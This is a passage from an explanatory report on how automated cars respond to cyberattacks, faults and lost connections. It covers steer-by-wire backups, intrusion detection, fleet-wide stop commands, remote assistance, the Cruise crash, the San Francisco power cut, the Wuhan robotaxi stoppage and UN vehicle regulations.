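In most cars a steel column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes. If the electronics only assist the driver, losing them makes the steering and pedal heavier but leaves both usable. These connections offer less protection if a computer can turn the wheel or release the brakes by itself. The Jeep had both connections, and its brake pedal still failed. Limiting the steering motor to about 3 newton-metres, as in NHTSA's earlier example, would let the driver overpower it, but only if the limit is built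 into the motor or its power supply, because an attacker might be able to raise a limit set in software.

Steer-by-wire replaces the steering column with sensors, cables and motors. The 2013 Infiniti Q50 kept a column that a clutch could connect if the electronics failed, while Tesla's Cybertruck has no mechanical connection. Without that connection, the steering wheel works only if the computers that read it and drive the motors work correctly. Having two separate sets of electronics protects against a broken cable, but an attacker may be able to reach both if they run the same software or accept commands from the same network.

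| Design | What a person can do if an attacker controls the car's main computers | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical steering and hydraulic brakes | Steer and brake with more effort, unless a computer can counteract them | Physical limits on the steering motor and on releasing the brakes |
| Steer-by-wire with a mechanical backup | Steer once the backup connects | A way to connect it that the attacker cannot block |
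| Steer-by-wire without a backup | Steer only if a protected set of electronics still works | A separate path from the wheel to the motors, closed to outside messages |
| No steering wheel or pedals | Nothing except request a stop or get out | A protected controller, a stop button wired to it, and doors that open by hand |

The design also determines whether the car can respond to an attack by switching off its internal network, a drastic step Miller suggested in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*. The driver might lose power steering and anti-lock brakes, but could still steer to the roadside and stop. Switching off the network works if the driver is alert and the car has mechanical controls. In a Level 3 car whose user is reading, it would leave nobody driving, and a steer-by-wire car without a backup could lose its steering.

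### Attacks through a company's servers

An attacker may be able to use software outside the car instead of breaking into the car itself. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 software vulnerabilities that the car industry reported between 2022 and 2024. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third were in external apps, websites and cloud services. Chip reports that this share had nearly tripled in a decade. These figures are for weaknesses rather than attacks, and a flaw in a phone app may expose a driver's address without affecting the brakes.

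Some flaws do let attackers control parts of the vehicle. In early 2026, two researchers found weaknesses in two carmakers' servers that let them unlock doors and start engines on any of the companies' connected cars in certain regions (Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes the effects). The companies quickly fixed the weaknesses, and the researchers did not report any control over steering or braking. But if a car carries out commands from its manufacturer's server, an attacker who controls that server can command the car too, however well it checks where its messages come from.

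An attack in March 2026 immobilised cars without taking control of them. Intoxalock makes breath-testing devices that US courts order some drivers to install after drink-driving convictions. The attack blocked the company's servers and left thousands of people unable to drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026). The cars would not start because the devices could not connect. Refusing to start without a connection may be sensible for a device that enforces a court order. But an ADS that needed constant permission from a server would stop in traffic if it lost its connection.

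In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested the outside connections of a new Chinese Yutong bus and a three-year-old Dutch VDL bus. It put them in a Norwegian mine to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter reports in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong had digital access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics, which someone could in theory exploit to affect the bus.

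That access included the battery and power management system, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), so the manufacturer could in theory disable a bus remotely. Ruter did not find the connection well hidden, though one would expect a secret way to switch buses off to be. Yutong denies that remote control is possible. It says updates need the operator's approval and do not affect vehicle control systems (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*).

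The two accounts partly concern different things, since Yutong describes how it uses its access and Ruter examined what that access would allow. A fleet operator has to plan for what the access would allow, because someone who steals the manufacturer's credentials need not follow its policies. Ruter has since tightened the requirements in its tenders and planned tests of more vehicles for 2026, according to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*.

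### Recognising an intruder

An intrusion detection system looks for signs that someone is interfering with the messages between a car's computers. It can check each message's timing, content and sender.

Many messages follow a regular schedule. If the steering computer normally reports every 20 milliseconds and its reports start to arrive every 10, something is wrong. Checking the timing is fast and takes little computing power, but it misses a false message that arrives on schedule.

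A vehicle can check whether a message's content is plausible, just as it checks sensor readings to detect faults. For example, a command for a parking manoeuvre is implausible on a motorway. But a false message may still seem plausible, because a gentle steering command that is normal on a bend is dangerous on a straight road.

The older networks in most cars do not identify which computer sent a message. Newer designs can add a cryptographic code that only a computer with the right key can produce. Detectors can also identify the sender from small physical differences between the computers. Cho and Shin (2016), in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, used tiny differences in the computers' clocks and reported a false-positive rate of 0.055%. Neither approach helps if the attacker controls the computer that normally sends the message.

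If the false-alarm rate of 0.055% applied to every message on a network that carries 1,000 messages a second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. To have only one false alarm every 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the detector could wrongly flag only one message in 36 billion. In practice, detectors combine evidence from many messages before they raise an alarm, which takes time.

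Test results may also overstate a detector's performance, because researchers usually supply the attacks, while a real attacker who knows how the detector works can try to evade it.

### Why the car cannot wait for certainty

Even a correct alarm may not distinguish an attack from a fault. Suppose a certain pattern of odd steering messages comes from an electrical fault once in a million hours of driving, and from an attack once in 100 million hours. When the pattern appears, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Further tests change the odds by a simple rule:

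new odds = old odds × (chance of the test result in an attack ÷ chance of it in a fault)

If a fault is initially 100 times as likely as an attack, a test result that is 100 times as likely in an attack as in a fault makes the two equally likely. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the probability of an attack to about 99%.

If the car needs 0.1 seconds to detect the pattern, 0.4 seconds for each of the two tests and 0.1 seconds to switch controllers, it responds after 1 second. In the earlier steering example, the car crossed the lane marking after 0.95 seconds. Without waiting for the tests, the car could switch after 0.2 seconds. Under the same assumptions about how quickly the backup corrects the movement, it would move 8 centimetres sideways instead of 2 metres.

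The first response should therefore suit both an attack and a fault. The car can diagnose the cause once it has slowed down or stopped.

How sure the car should be depends on the response. Let p be the probability of an attack, B the harm that the response prevents if there is one, and C the harm that it causes if there is not. The response is worthwhile if

p > C / (B + C)

The values below are illustrative and treat each response separately.

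| Response | Harm if there is no attack (C) | Harm prevented in an attack (B) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut outside connections | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Switch to a protected controller | 1 | 80 | 1.2% |
| Slow down | 2 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Stop in the lane | 20 | 80 | 20% |

With these values, a 1% suspicion of hacking justifies cutting the car's outside connections but not stopping it on a motorway. The thresholds would differ from road to road. A much weaker suspicion would justify stopping the car in an empty car park, where stopping does little harm.

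### The order of responses

The car should usually cut its outside connections first because it can do so almost instantly and reverse it later. Electrive reports that the Yutong bus is easy to isolate because its critical functions have only one access point, and that Ruter can delay incoming signals to examine them. A car can likewise block incoming commands while still reporting its position and condition.

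Isolation does not remove harmful software that is already in the car. It is also the wrong response if the ADS needs the connection to drive safely, which is a good reason not to design an ADS that way. In a robotaxi, cutting every link also cuts off the remote assistant, so passengers need a separate way to call for help.

If the main computer may be under an attacker's control, a small protected controller can take over. Like any spare computer, it needs its own power supply and its own connections to the brakes and steering. It also needs enough sensors to follow the lane and avoid obstacles. It should not run a copy of the main software or accept outside commands while the car is moving.

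The protected controller is less capable than the full ADS, so switching to it at a busy junction after a weak alarm could cause a crash. The controller also does not help if an attacker is feeding it false sensor readings or controls the electronics that drive the steering motor. Because it accepts so few updates, engineers will find it hard to correct mistakes in it.

Slowing down limits the damage from a crash when it is unclear which of the car's systems are reliable, because halving the speed cuts the crash energy to a quarter. But a car doing 60 kilometres an hour on a motorway where others do 120 can be a danger, since a driver 100 metres behind reaches it in 6 seconds. The protected controller should therefore reduce speed gradually, with the hazard lights on, and brake hard only if it can no longer detect the road or the car stops responding to its steering commands.

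A car that may have been hacked should usually stop before it asks the people inside to do anything complicated. It should not stop on a railway crossing, in a tunnel or in a fast lane if the protected controller can still drive it a little further. If the controller can brake but not steer, the car may have to stop where it is.

A person comes last in this order because they may take over too late, as in other sudden failures. The request to take over and the on-screen message about which parts still work may also be false. An alert person should still be able to brake or steer at any time if the path from their controls is protected. That might let them respond to something the detectors missed, as Greenberg did when he steered the Jeep to the exit ramp.

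If the car requests a takeover, it should first test the person's controls through the protected controller. It should not hand over if an attacker might control the steering or brakes, because the person would then be responsible for a car they couldn't control. A warning light wired directly to the protected controller is more trustworthy than the entertainment screen. Once the car has stopped, a person can help by getting everyone out, calling the police and preventing the car from being restarted.

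### Stop commands across a fleet

A company that discovers an attack may want a single command that stops all its cars, but an attacker who gains control of that command can block roads throughout a city. In 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them among fast-moving traffic, because of what police called a malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). An attacker could time a similar stoppage for rush hour or target the roads around a hospital.

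Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 sudden stops causes a collision. A false alarm that stops one car then carries little risk, but a false command that stops 4,488 cars would cause four or five collisions, and the stationary cars might also delay ambulances.

Companies can reduce this danger by limiting what the command does. A command to finish the current trip, park and accept no new passengers is much less useful to an attacker than a command to stop at once. Each car can also check its own condition and choose where to stop, so that a false command does not override working sensors.

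The company could also send the order in stages. At 50 cars a minute, stopping the whole fleet would take about 90 minutes, and staff who noticed a false command after five minutes could cancel it for nearly 95% of the cars. In a real attack, however, the last cars would keep driving for that whole time. Stopping all the cars at once makes sense if the company has strong evidence that they are about to do something worse than block traffic. The company should then require approval from two people using separate systems, which makes a false order harder to send but also delays a genuine one.

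### Remote access as a remedy and a way in

The Jeep recall shows why manufacturers want remote access. FCA US recalled about 1.42 million vehicles and offered the repair through dealers or as a download that owners could install themselves. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that the vehicles were updated slowly.

| Date of report | Vehicles repaired | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
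| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |

A year after the recall, about 280,000 vehicles still lacked the repair. The company reprogrammed the radios in some 2014 Grand Cherokees remotely, so their owners did not have to visit a dealer (FCA US's *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*). Remote repair was the quickest fix, and it used the same connection that had made the vehicles vulnerable.

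Ruter's two buses show the same trade-off. The VDL bus had no remote updates and so, according to electrive, no access point from outside, but this also meant engineers could not fix its software remotely. Which bus is safer depends on how often attackers get in through the update system and how often engineers need to fix a dangerous flaw quickly.

Remote updates do not guarantee a quick repair. Volkswagen took 18 months to start updating cars after researchers found a way into the ID.4's comfort functions and microphone, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. Volkswagen says the flaw never endangered customers. Many carmakers can update the entertainment screen remotely but not the brake and steering controllers (Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*). That claim comes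 from the eSync Alliance, an industry group that promotes remote updates. However, a controller without remote updates also gives an attacker one less way in.

Remote driving makes a hack more dangerous, because anyone who can send a valid command can steer the car. It is also a poor response to a suspected attack, since it depends on the connection that the car should cut first. If a company needs to move a stopped car remotely, it should use a separate link with its own keys, restrict the car to walking pace and leave automatic braking to the protected controller.

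Remote assistance gives an attacker less power as long as the ADS can refuse bad advice. An intruder could tell the car that a person lying in the road is an empty bag. The ADS should therefore accept advice about an uncertain object only when its sensors do not contradict it, and should then drive past slowly. This rule will sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bag that its software has mistaken for a person, and somebody may have to move it.

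### What UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to prepare both their vehicles and their own organisations for attacks. Each vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and preserve data for investigators. Approval authorities check the manufacturer's documents and test a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer has rated as high.

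The manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles after selling them and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. This monitoring must respect owners' and drivers' privacy, particularly their consent, which may limit what the manufacturer can collect. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate that the manufacturer needs for approval.

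The regulation also covers a company's servers. Its list of threats includes employees who abuse their access, outsiders who break into the servers, and attacks that stop a server that vehicles rely on. A manufacturer therefore has to consider cases like Intoxalock's as well as attacks on the car itself.

These requirements leave the main driving decisions to the manufacturer. They set no minimum detection rate and no deadline in seconds, and they do not specify whether a car under attack should stop or hand over control. Manufacturers must deal with threats and vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the requirements do not define "reasonable". Eighteen months might be a reasonable time to fix a flaw that lets someone turn on the wipers, but it would be too long for a flaw that disables the brakes.

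ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard, describes how a manufacturer can organise this work. The UK's approval authority considers the UN requirements to be closely aligned with it (Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*). Engineers rate each threat by the harm it could cause and how feasible the attack is. The manufacturer then monitors for new weaknesses, assesses them and prepares a plan for each incident, setting out the remedies, who is responsible and whom to inform.

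The standard does not prescribe particular technologies, so two manufacturers can both follow it and respond differently to the same attack. One manufacturer's car might switch to a protected controller and pull over, while the other's issues a takeover request. To judge either response, an approval authority would need to see tests of whether the car can still stop, and whether the person's brake pedal still works, when the attacker already controls the main computer.

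## Stopping without a driver and getting help from a remote operator

Many responses to a failure or an attack end with the car stopping by itself. A robotaxi has few other options at first, because its passengers cannot drive it and a remote operator may take seconds or minutes to answer. Where it can stop depends on which of its systems still work.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or at the next exit

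Kröger and Brettin follow the international standard ISO 23793-1 in distinguishing stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. They also consider "limping", in which a car with reduced abilities drives slowly to a safer place, such as the next motorway exit. A car needs more of its equipment to work when it has to travel further.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main danger |
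|---|---|---|
| In its lane | One brake circuit, a controller with power and, on a bend, the steering | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| On the shoulder | The same, plus steering on any road and sensors that cover the next lane and the shoulder | A collision while it changes lanes |
| At an exit or in a car park | The same, plus the motor, the forward sensors and several minutes of backup power | A second failure on the way, or fast traffic behind a slow car |

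In the earlier example, a car took about 8 seconds and 139 metres to stop from 120 kilometres an hour. If that car cannot steer on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up almost 10 metres off course, so even stopping in the lane usually requires some steering. Driving 5 kilometres to an exit at 60 kilometres an hour takes 5 minutes, so the backup battery has to last about 36 times as long as it would for the stop.

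Stopping in the lane is the easiest option to guarantee, but on a motorway it is usually the most dangerous. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its remote staff did not respond (Aurora, 2026). Stopping in the lane is less risky in a city, where traffic is slower and drivers expect stationary cars.

Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time. A car that loses its steering in a tunnel may have no better option than stopping in its lane, which is still dangerous. Even a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes.

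In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE International to change its definition of a minimal risk condition so that a stop must be reasonably safe to qualify. He also says that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

Kröger and Brettin suggest that an automated car should perhaps not use a road where stopping would leave it in an unacceptable position. Applied strictly, this would exclude every tunnel without a shoulder, although people drive through such tunnels in cars that can also break down. They cite a less strict test that considers how often the car has to stop, how risky the position is and how readily someone can resolve the situation. A tunnel might pass if breakdowns there were very rare and a recovery crew were stationed at the entrance.

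### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Leaving the traffic lane can also be the wrong choice. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

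Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over. A camera on the left of the car showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

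The car's brakes, steering and sensors still worked, so a rule that checked only for working equipment would have let it pull over. The rule also needed to require knowing that nobody was under the car or against it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. California's DMV had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise's staff had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

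Staying still is also risky, because after a light bump on a freeway the next vehicle may hit the stationary car. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote operator has confirmed it. The letter does not explain how a car would rule out a person underneath it. A reasonable rule would be to stay still after any impact that might involve a pedestrian or cyclist, and to pull over only when the sensors clearly show that the car has hit another vehicle or an object.

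### Advising a car or driving it

Markey had asked seven American companies how their remote operators work. Waymo replied that its assistants do not watch the cars. When the ADS encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, and one of them answers and returns to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds. The ADS keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the ambiguity before anyone answers, and can reject the advice.

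Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, the car takes about 17 seconds to cover 15 metres. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

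Tesla goes further by letting a remote operator control the car directly, which its letter to Markey of 26 March 2026 describes as a last resort after other measures have failed. The operator can take over only when the car is stationary or almost stationary, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. Tesla says it allows this so that the operator can promptly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for Tesla staff or the emergency services.

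| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | The ADS | The operator |
| Effect of a delay | Advice may be out of date, but the ADS can compare it with what its sensors show | The operator reacts to an old picture while the car keeps moving |
| What the operator must see | Whatever the ADS is unsure about | Everything close to the car, on all sides |
| Cars per operator | Many, one after another | One at a time |
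| If the connection fails | The ADS drives on or stops | The car must brake, or the ADS must take control back |

Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If someone drove a car over such a link, the delays to the picture and to each command would add up to 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before adding the operator's reaction time. During that delay, the car would travel 1.3 or 2.2 metres at 10 miles an hour and 9 or 16 metres at 70 miles an hour, which is a good reason to restrict remote driving to very low speeds.

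*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the communication delays that the companies reported. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. Nuro's was 200 milliseconds, and Motional's was 300 from the car to the operator and 80 in the other direction. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and finds no equivalent limit for remote assistance.

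Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of assistants abroad partly because of the longer delay. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. An assistant giving advice takes seconds to look at the picture and answer, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference, and the quality of the answer matters much more.

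All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. An ADS can reject a path that would hit something it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer from an assistant, because it requests help when it cannot resolve a situation with confidence.

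Remote operators also depend on what the car sends them. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the ADS's sensors pick up and view the actions it plans. This helps when the software misinterprets a clear image, but not when a camera is dirty or broken. A person standing beside the car could look underneath it, but a remote operator can do so only if a camera points there.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. This ratio doesn't measure their workload, because some cars are parked and some requests need assistants with special training. Driving many cars remotely at once would require far more staff.

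None of the seven companies told Markey how often its operators intervene. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, and Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Motional's figures are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its ADS drives, because the ADS resolves most of them alone. The number still matters for staffing, because a person must handle every request that the ADS cannot resolve.

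### Crashes under Tesla's remote operators

Tesla has told NHTSA of five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the car-news site Electrek.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
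| January 2026 | Austin | A barrier at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A rubbish container in an alley | 1 mph |

In the first two crashes, the car carried an employee as a safety monitor and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor in the July 2025 crash had requested help because the car would not move. The two August crashes caused only property damage.

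All four known speeds were below Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour. The limit reduces the force of a crash, but an operator can still misjudge a gap between two parked vehicles. Delay or a poor view of the car's corners may have contributed, but the published descriptions do not establish a cause.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive. Five crashes would be alarming if operators had made 50 remote drives, but might be better than leaving cars in the way if they had made 50,000. Operators also take over mainly where the ADS has failed to find a way through, so they face harder manoeuvres than an average driver.

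### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

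Waymo's staff told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars operated well early in the power cut, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the power cut lasted into the evening, requests increased and answers took longer. Waymo did not cancel trips already under way, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the utility's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic.

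*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the city's account and cites Waymo's own figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops, but in the other 64 or so, somebody may have had to move it by hand.

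| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3 to 8 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers call Waymo's hotline 31 times, for 2 hours and 36 minutes in total |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
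| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

One staff member spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline, mostly on hold. Earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo five times without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

SFMTA admits it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It found 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its busy staff undercounted them. Suspending the service did not end the problem, because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot through the same dark junctions.

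The power cut also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, writing before Waymo explained the backlog, suggested that cars might have lost contact with their assistants or rejected all their advice. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. A system that treats each car separately might spend time on one that cannot move until the car in front does.

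Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer confirmation requests when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also told the city that it had set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Sending fewer requests reduces waiting, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

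### The Wuhan stoppage

Most of the cars in San Francisco eventually moved again, but on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not continue. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so perhaps a tenth of them stopped.

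The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause. They said passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported some stayed in the cars for almost two hours.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 published a hundred days after the event, gives a fuller explanation. It reports that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk response that made them stop where they were, including on the city's ring roads. It puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and says that several vehicles ran into stationary robotaxis from behind. The police statement, as Reuters reported it, mentions no collisions, but there may have been some in which nobody was hurt.

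Accounts of the emergency button differ too. According to 凤凰网科技, neither the button nor the telephone on the rear screen brought effective help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger who reached customer service within about 15 seconds. The screen had shown a message that staff would arrive in 5 minutes, but nobody had come after 10. The employee on the phone described a network fault, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. The two reports may describe different cars.

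Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day and resumed it in some outer districts in August. By early September it had not published the cause or what it had changed.

If the press account is right, the cars stopped even though their brakes, steering and sensors may all have been working. Losing contact with a server does not make a road more dangerous, so a car that can still drive should at least find a shoulder or a side street before it stops. According to 凤凰网科技, the final draft of China's new standard requires an ADS to choose a reasonable response by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Waymo says its cars can keep driving to a suitable place if they lose contact with remote assistance, and Zoox says its robotaxis can drive fully without a connection. Designing cars this way also makes them less dependent on a link that an attacker might use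 or block.

### When many cars need help at once

A control room can serve many cars because they rarely need help at the same moment. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty update affects many cars at once, just as the common causes described earlier affect redundant sensors. When requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the queue can grow very quickly.

The following calculation is illustrative and does not use Waymo's staffing. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening each car makes a request once every 40 minutes, which adds up to about 20 a minute, and almost nobody waits. When demand exceeds capacity, the queue grows until

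cars waiting = total cars − (answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests)

| Driving time between one car's requests | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | About 10, all being served | 30 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

Requests can double without overloading the operators, but when they reach two and a half times the normal rate, a fifth of the fleet is waiting for help. The real outcome could be worse, because waiting cars block others, which then also need help.

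At the ten-minute rate, doubling the number of operators or halving the number of requests would bring demand back to capacity. Trained operators are hard to find at short notice, so it helps more if cars can handle the common problem themselves. A company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre.

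Where a car waits for a remote operator matters as much as the length of the queue. Ten cars stopped in the middle of junctions can block a district, causing far more trouble than a hundred parked at the kerb. A car should therefore request help before it enters a junction, and pull over if it gets no answer within a set time.

Moving cars by hand takes even longer. If 64 cars need a crew, and ten crews each take 30 minutes per car, the last car stays in place for more than three hours. Calls from the fire service need a separate line with its own staff, so that an ambulance doesn't have to wait behind routine requests.

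### Who may restart a stopped car

Kröger and Brettin argue that rules and research usually cover only what happens until the car has stopped, although somebody must then decide whether it should drive on, stay or limp to a safer place. They compare options for who may take a car out of a minimal risk condition.

| Rule or standard | Who may end the stop |
|---|---|
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | The ADS, an operator on board, a remote operator or a combination of them, after confirming that the cause has gone |
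| German rules | A remote supervisor, who approves a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, or suggests another if the car requests it |
| Swiss rules | An operator approves the manoeuvre; if the ADS cannot carry it out, only a driver at the scene may move the car |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always be involved |

The EU wording seems to let a car restart after checking itself, while the ISO standard does not. Self-checks are quick and need no operator, but they can repeat the mistake that caused the problem. The Cruise car had already misjudged what it had hit, so a check based on the same judgement might well have found that it was safe to move.

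Human approval is safer only if the person has independent information and enough time. Kröger and Brettin think operators are likely to make mistakes, at least until they gain experience. An operator may have little to do and then suddenly have to manage an emergency, while looking after several cars and relying only on the car's own sensors for information. Bainbridge described the same combination of boredom and sudden difficulty in the work of plant operators.

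It also matters which stops count as a minimal risk condition under the ISO standard. If every pause of more than two minutes in San Francisco had counted, all 1,593 would have needed a person's involvement before the car could continue, and the queue would have been even longer. But if a pause in a junction does not count, a car can block traffic for ten minutes without ever reaching the state that is supposed to make it safe.

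Even a car that has passed its checks may be safer staying where it is, depending on where it has stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to arrive, and that driving slowly to the shoulder and rejoining fast traffic each carry a 0.3% chance of causing a crash. If the car is stopped in a fast lane, where its chance of being hit might be 1 in 1,000 each minute, waiting for the crew carries a risk of about 2%, so it should move to the shoulder. Once there, its chance of being hit might be 1 in 100,000 each minute. The risk of waiting is then only 0.02%, so the car should stay until the crew arrives or the road clears.

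Moving a damaged car brings other dangers, and sometimes neither moving it nor leaving it in place is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin point out that the remote connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have seen it standing still may not expect it to move.

Kröger and Brettin expect future cars to check their own condition and plan their own return to traffic, but think remote operators and people at the scene will be essential in the early years. They also note that fleets add problems, such as a shoulder too small for several stopped vehicles.

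In San Francisco, the person who attends to a stalled robotaxi is often a firefighter. According to SFMTA, crews first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that emergency crews do too much of this work. One alternative discussed there was for Waymo to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a meal delivery service, to attend to stalled cars.

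## What regulations require at a failure and who answers for it

Rules for automated vehicles specify how a car should stop in much more detail than who should move it afterwards. UN Regulation 157 sets an unusually precise timetable for the handover. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 features for motorways. It initially limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. In January 2023 an amendment raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes.

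### The ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car has to make one depends on what has gone wrong.

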